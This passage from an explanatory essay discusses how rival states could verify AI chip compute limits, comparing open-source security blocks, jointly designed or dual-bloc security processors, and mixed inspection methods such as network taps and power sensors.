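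CFR argues against chip sales to China because they would help Chinese laboratories close the gap with American ones. A government that agreed would want a great deal of verification in return for allowing them. The buyer's government must also consent, and the H20 dispute showed that permission from Washington does not guarantee sales in China. Beijing might accept a feature that helps owners prove a claim when they choose to, but it would be much less likely to accept one that lets an American company slow the chip down.

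The offer also has no value to Huawei, which does not need an American export licence to sell its chips in China. A comparable offer would have to include advanced memory or access to TSMC's factories, which US controls are meant to deny the company.

### Open-source security blocks

Makers could instead share a design for the root of trust. In 2019 Google, the non-profit engineering company lowRISC and other partners announced OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip. In 2022 AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA presented Caliptra, an open-source block that goes inside a larger data-centre chip, where it measures the firmware and signs reports. Petrie and colleagues recommend these two designs as starting points for their guarantee processor.

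With a common block, a verifier could study one design instead of five and read reports in one format. Smaller makers could adopt it instead of developing their own, and Huawei could in principle copy the published files. Caliptra's members joined for commercial reasons, and this is the only one of the four approaches that several major makers have begun to follow without an agreement between states.

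Makers using the same design would not necessarily share a key, so each verifier would still decide whose root to accept. Chinese government customers might also want the block to use Chinese algorithms, as they did with the Trusted Cryptography Module.

A published design does not prove that a finished chip follows it, because a factory could add a few hidden circuits among billions. Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how a researcher can establish whether a scan of a chip matches its published description. They list adoption by leading chips as a separate challenge, and name untrusted suppliers among the main security weaknesses of any check that relies on the AI chip itself.

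### Designs that rival states could both accept

The states could examine a design together. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect an international body to begin with a "better-than-nothing" interim standard and then choose among three ways to build trust.

Vetting an existing design would be the quickest route, but Aarne and Petrie expect commercial products to be too weak, since makers rush chips to market and buyers can rarely judge their security. An open-source design would avoid some of these problems, but suspicious states might still fear that someone had deliberately introduced a subtle flaw. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards.

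The body could also develop a new design in which every participant has to justify each choice to the others. This makes weaknesses harder to hide but takes longer. They think this approach suits the tamper-proof enclosure best. Experts can check software and logic after the fact, sometimes with mathematical proofs, but have no comparable method for physical defences.

The third option needs the least trust. Each bloc would make its own security processor to the same specification, and everything would pass through both. The device would lock if their outputs differed, so a backdoor in one would be useless unless the other had it too. Enclosures from different blocs could also be nested inside one another. Aarne and Petrie suggest that security costs might rise from 5% to 10% of the chip's price, which they consider tolerable.

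A chip with two processors also stops working if either one fails. If each processor failed in 0.5% of chips a year, an owner of 100,000 chips would lose about 1,000 a year instead of 500. A bloc could also deliberately cause mismatches to lock its rival's chips. Aarne and Petrie see a similar danger in having each bloc build the protection for the other's chips. They think this could work for the enclosure but not for the guarantee processor, because a hidden flaw in the processor's licence system would let one bloc restrict the other's computing.

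These designs would also take years, and Huawei and NVIDIA would have to build them into their products. If either the Chinese or the US government refused, the arrangement would fail.

### Different checks for different makers

An agreement can use different verification methods on each side. Scher and Thiergart treat physical inspections and on-chip features as alternative ways to locate chips, so American chips could sign reports while inspectors counted Huawei's. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers, each of which could verify compliance by itself if states implemented it fully. Network taps and power sensors do not require a state to trust the other side's chipmaker.

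The checks would still have to suit each maker's machines. NVIDIA links 72 Blackwell GPUs in a rack at full speed, and connections between racks are about nine times slower. A tap between racks would miss traffic inside a rack, but a rack has the computing power of about 180 H100s and would need about 64 days to reach a limit of 10^24 operations. Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its next system links 8,192 Ascends, with the computing power of about 4,100 H100s, and could reach that limit in under three days. A tap at the edge of that system would miss the entire run, so inspectors would have to put taps inside it, where connections are far faster.

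The evidence would also differ in precision. If power sensors at Horinger were accurate to within 5%, they could miss the work of about 4,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 10^24 operations every three days. The same hidden capacity would need more than nine months to reach a limit of 10^26 operations. Two sides that check each other by different methods would therefore have to set a limit that the less precise method can enforce.
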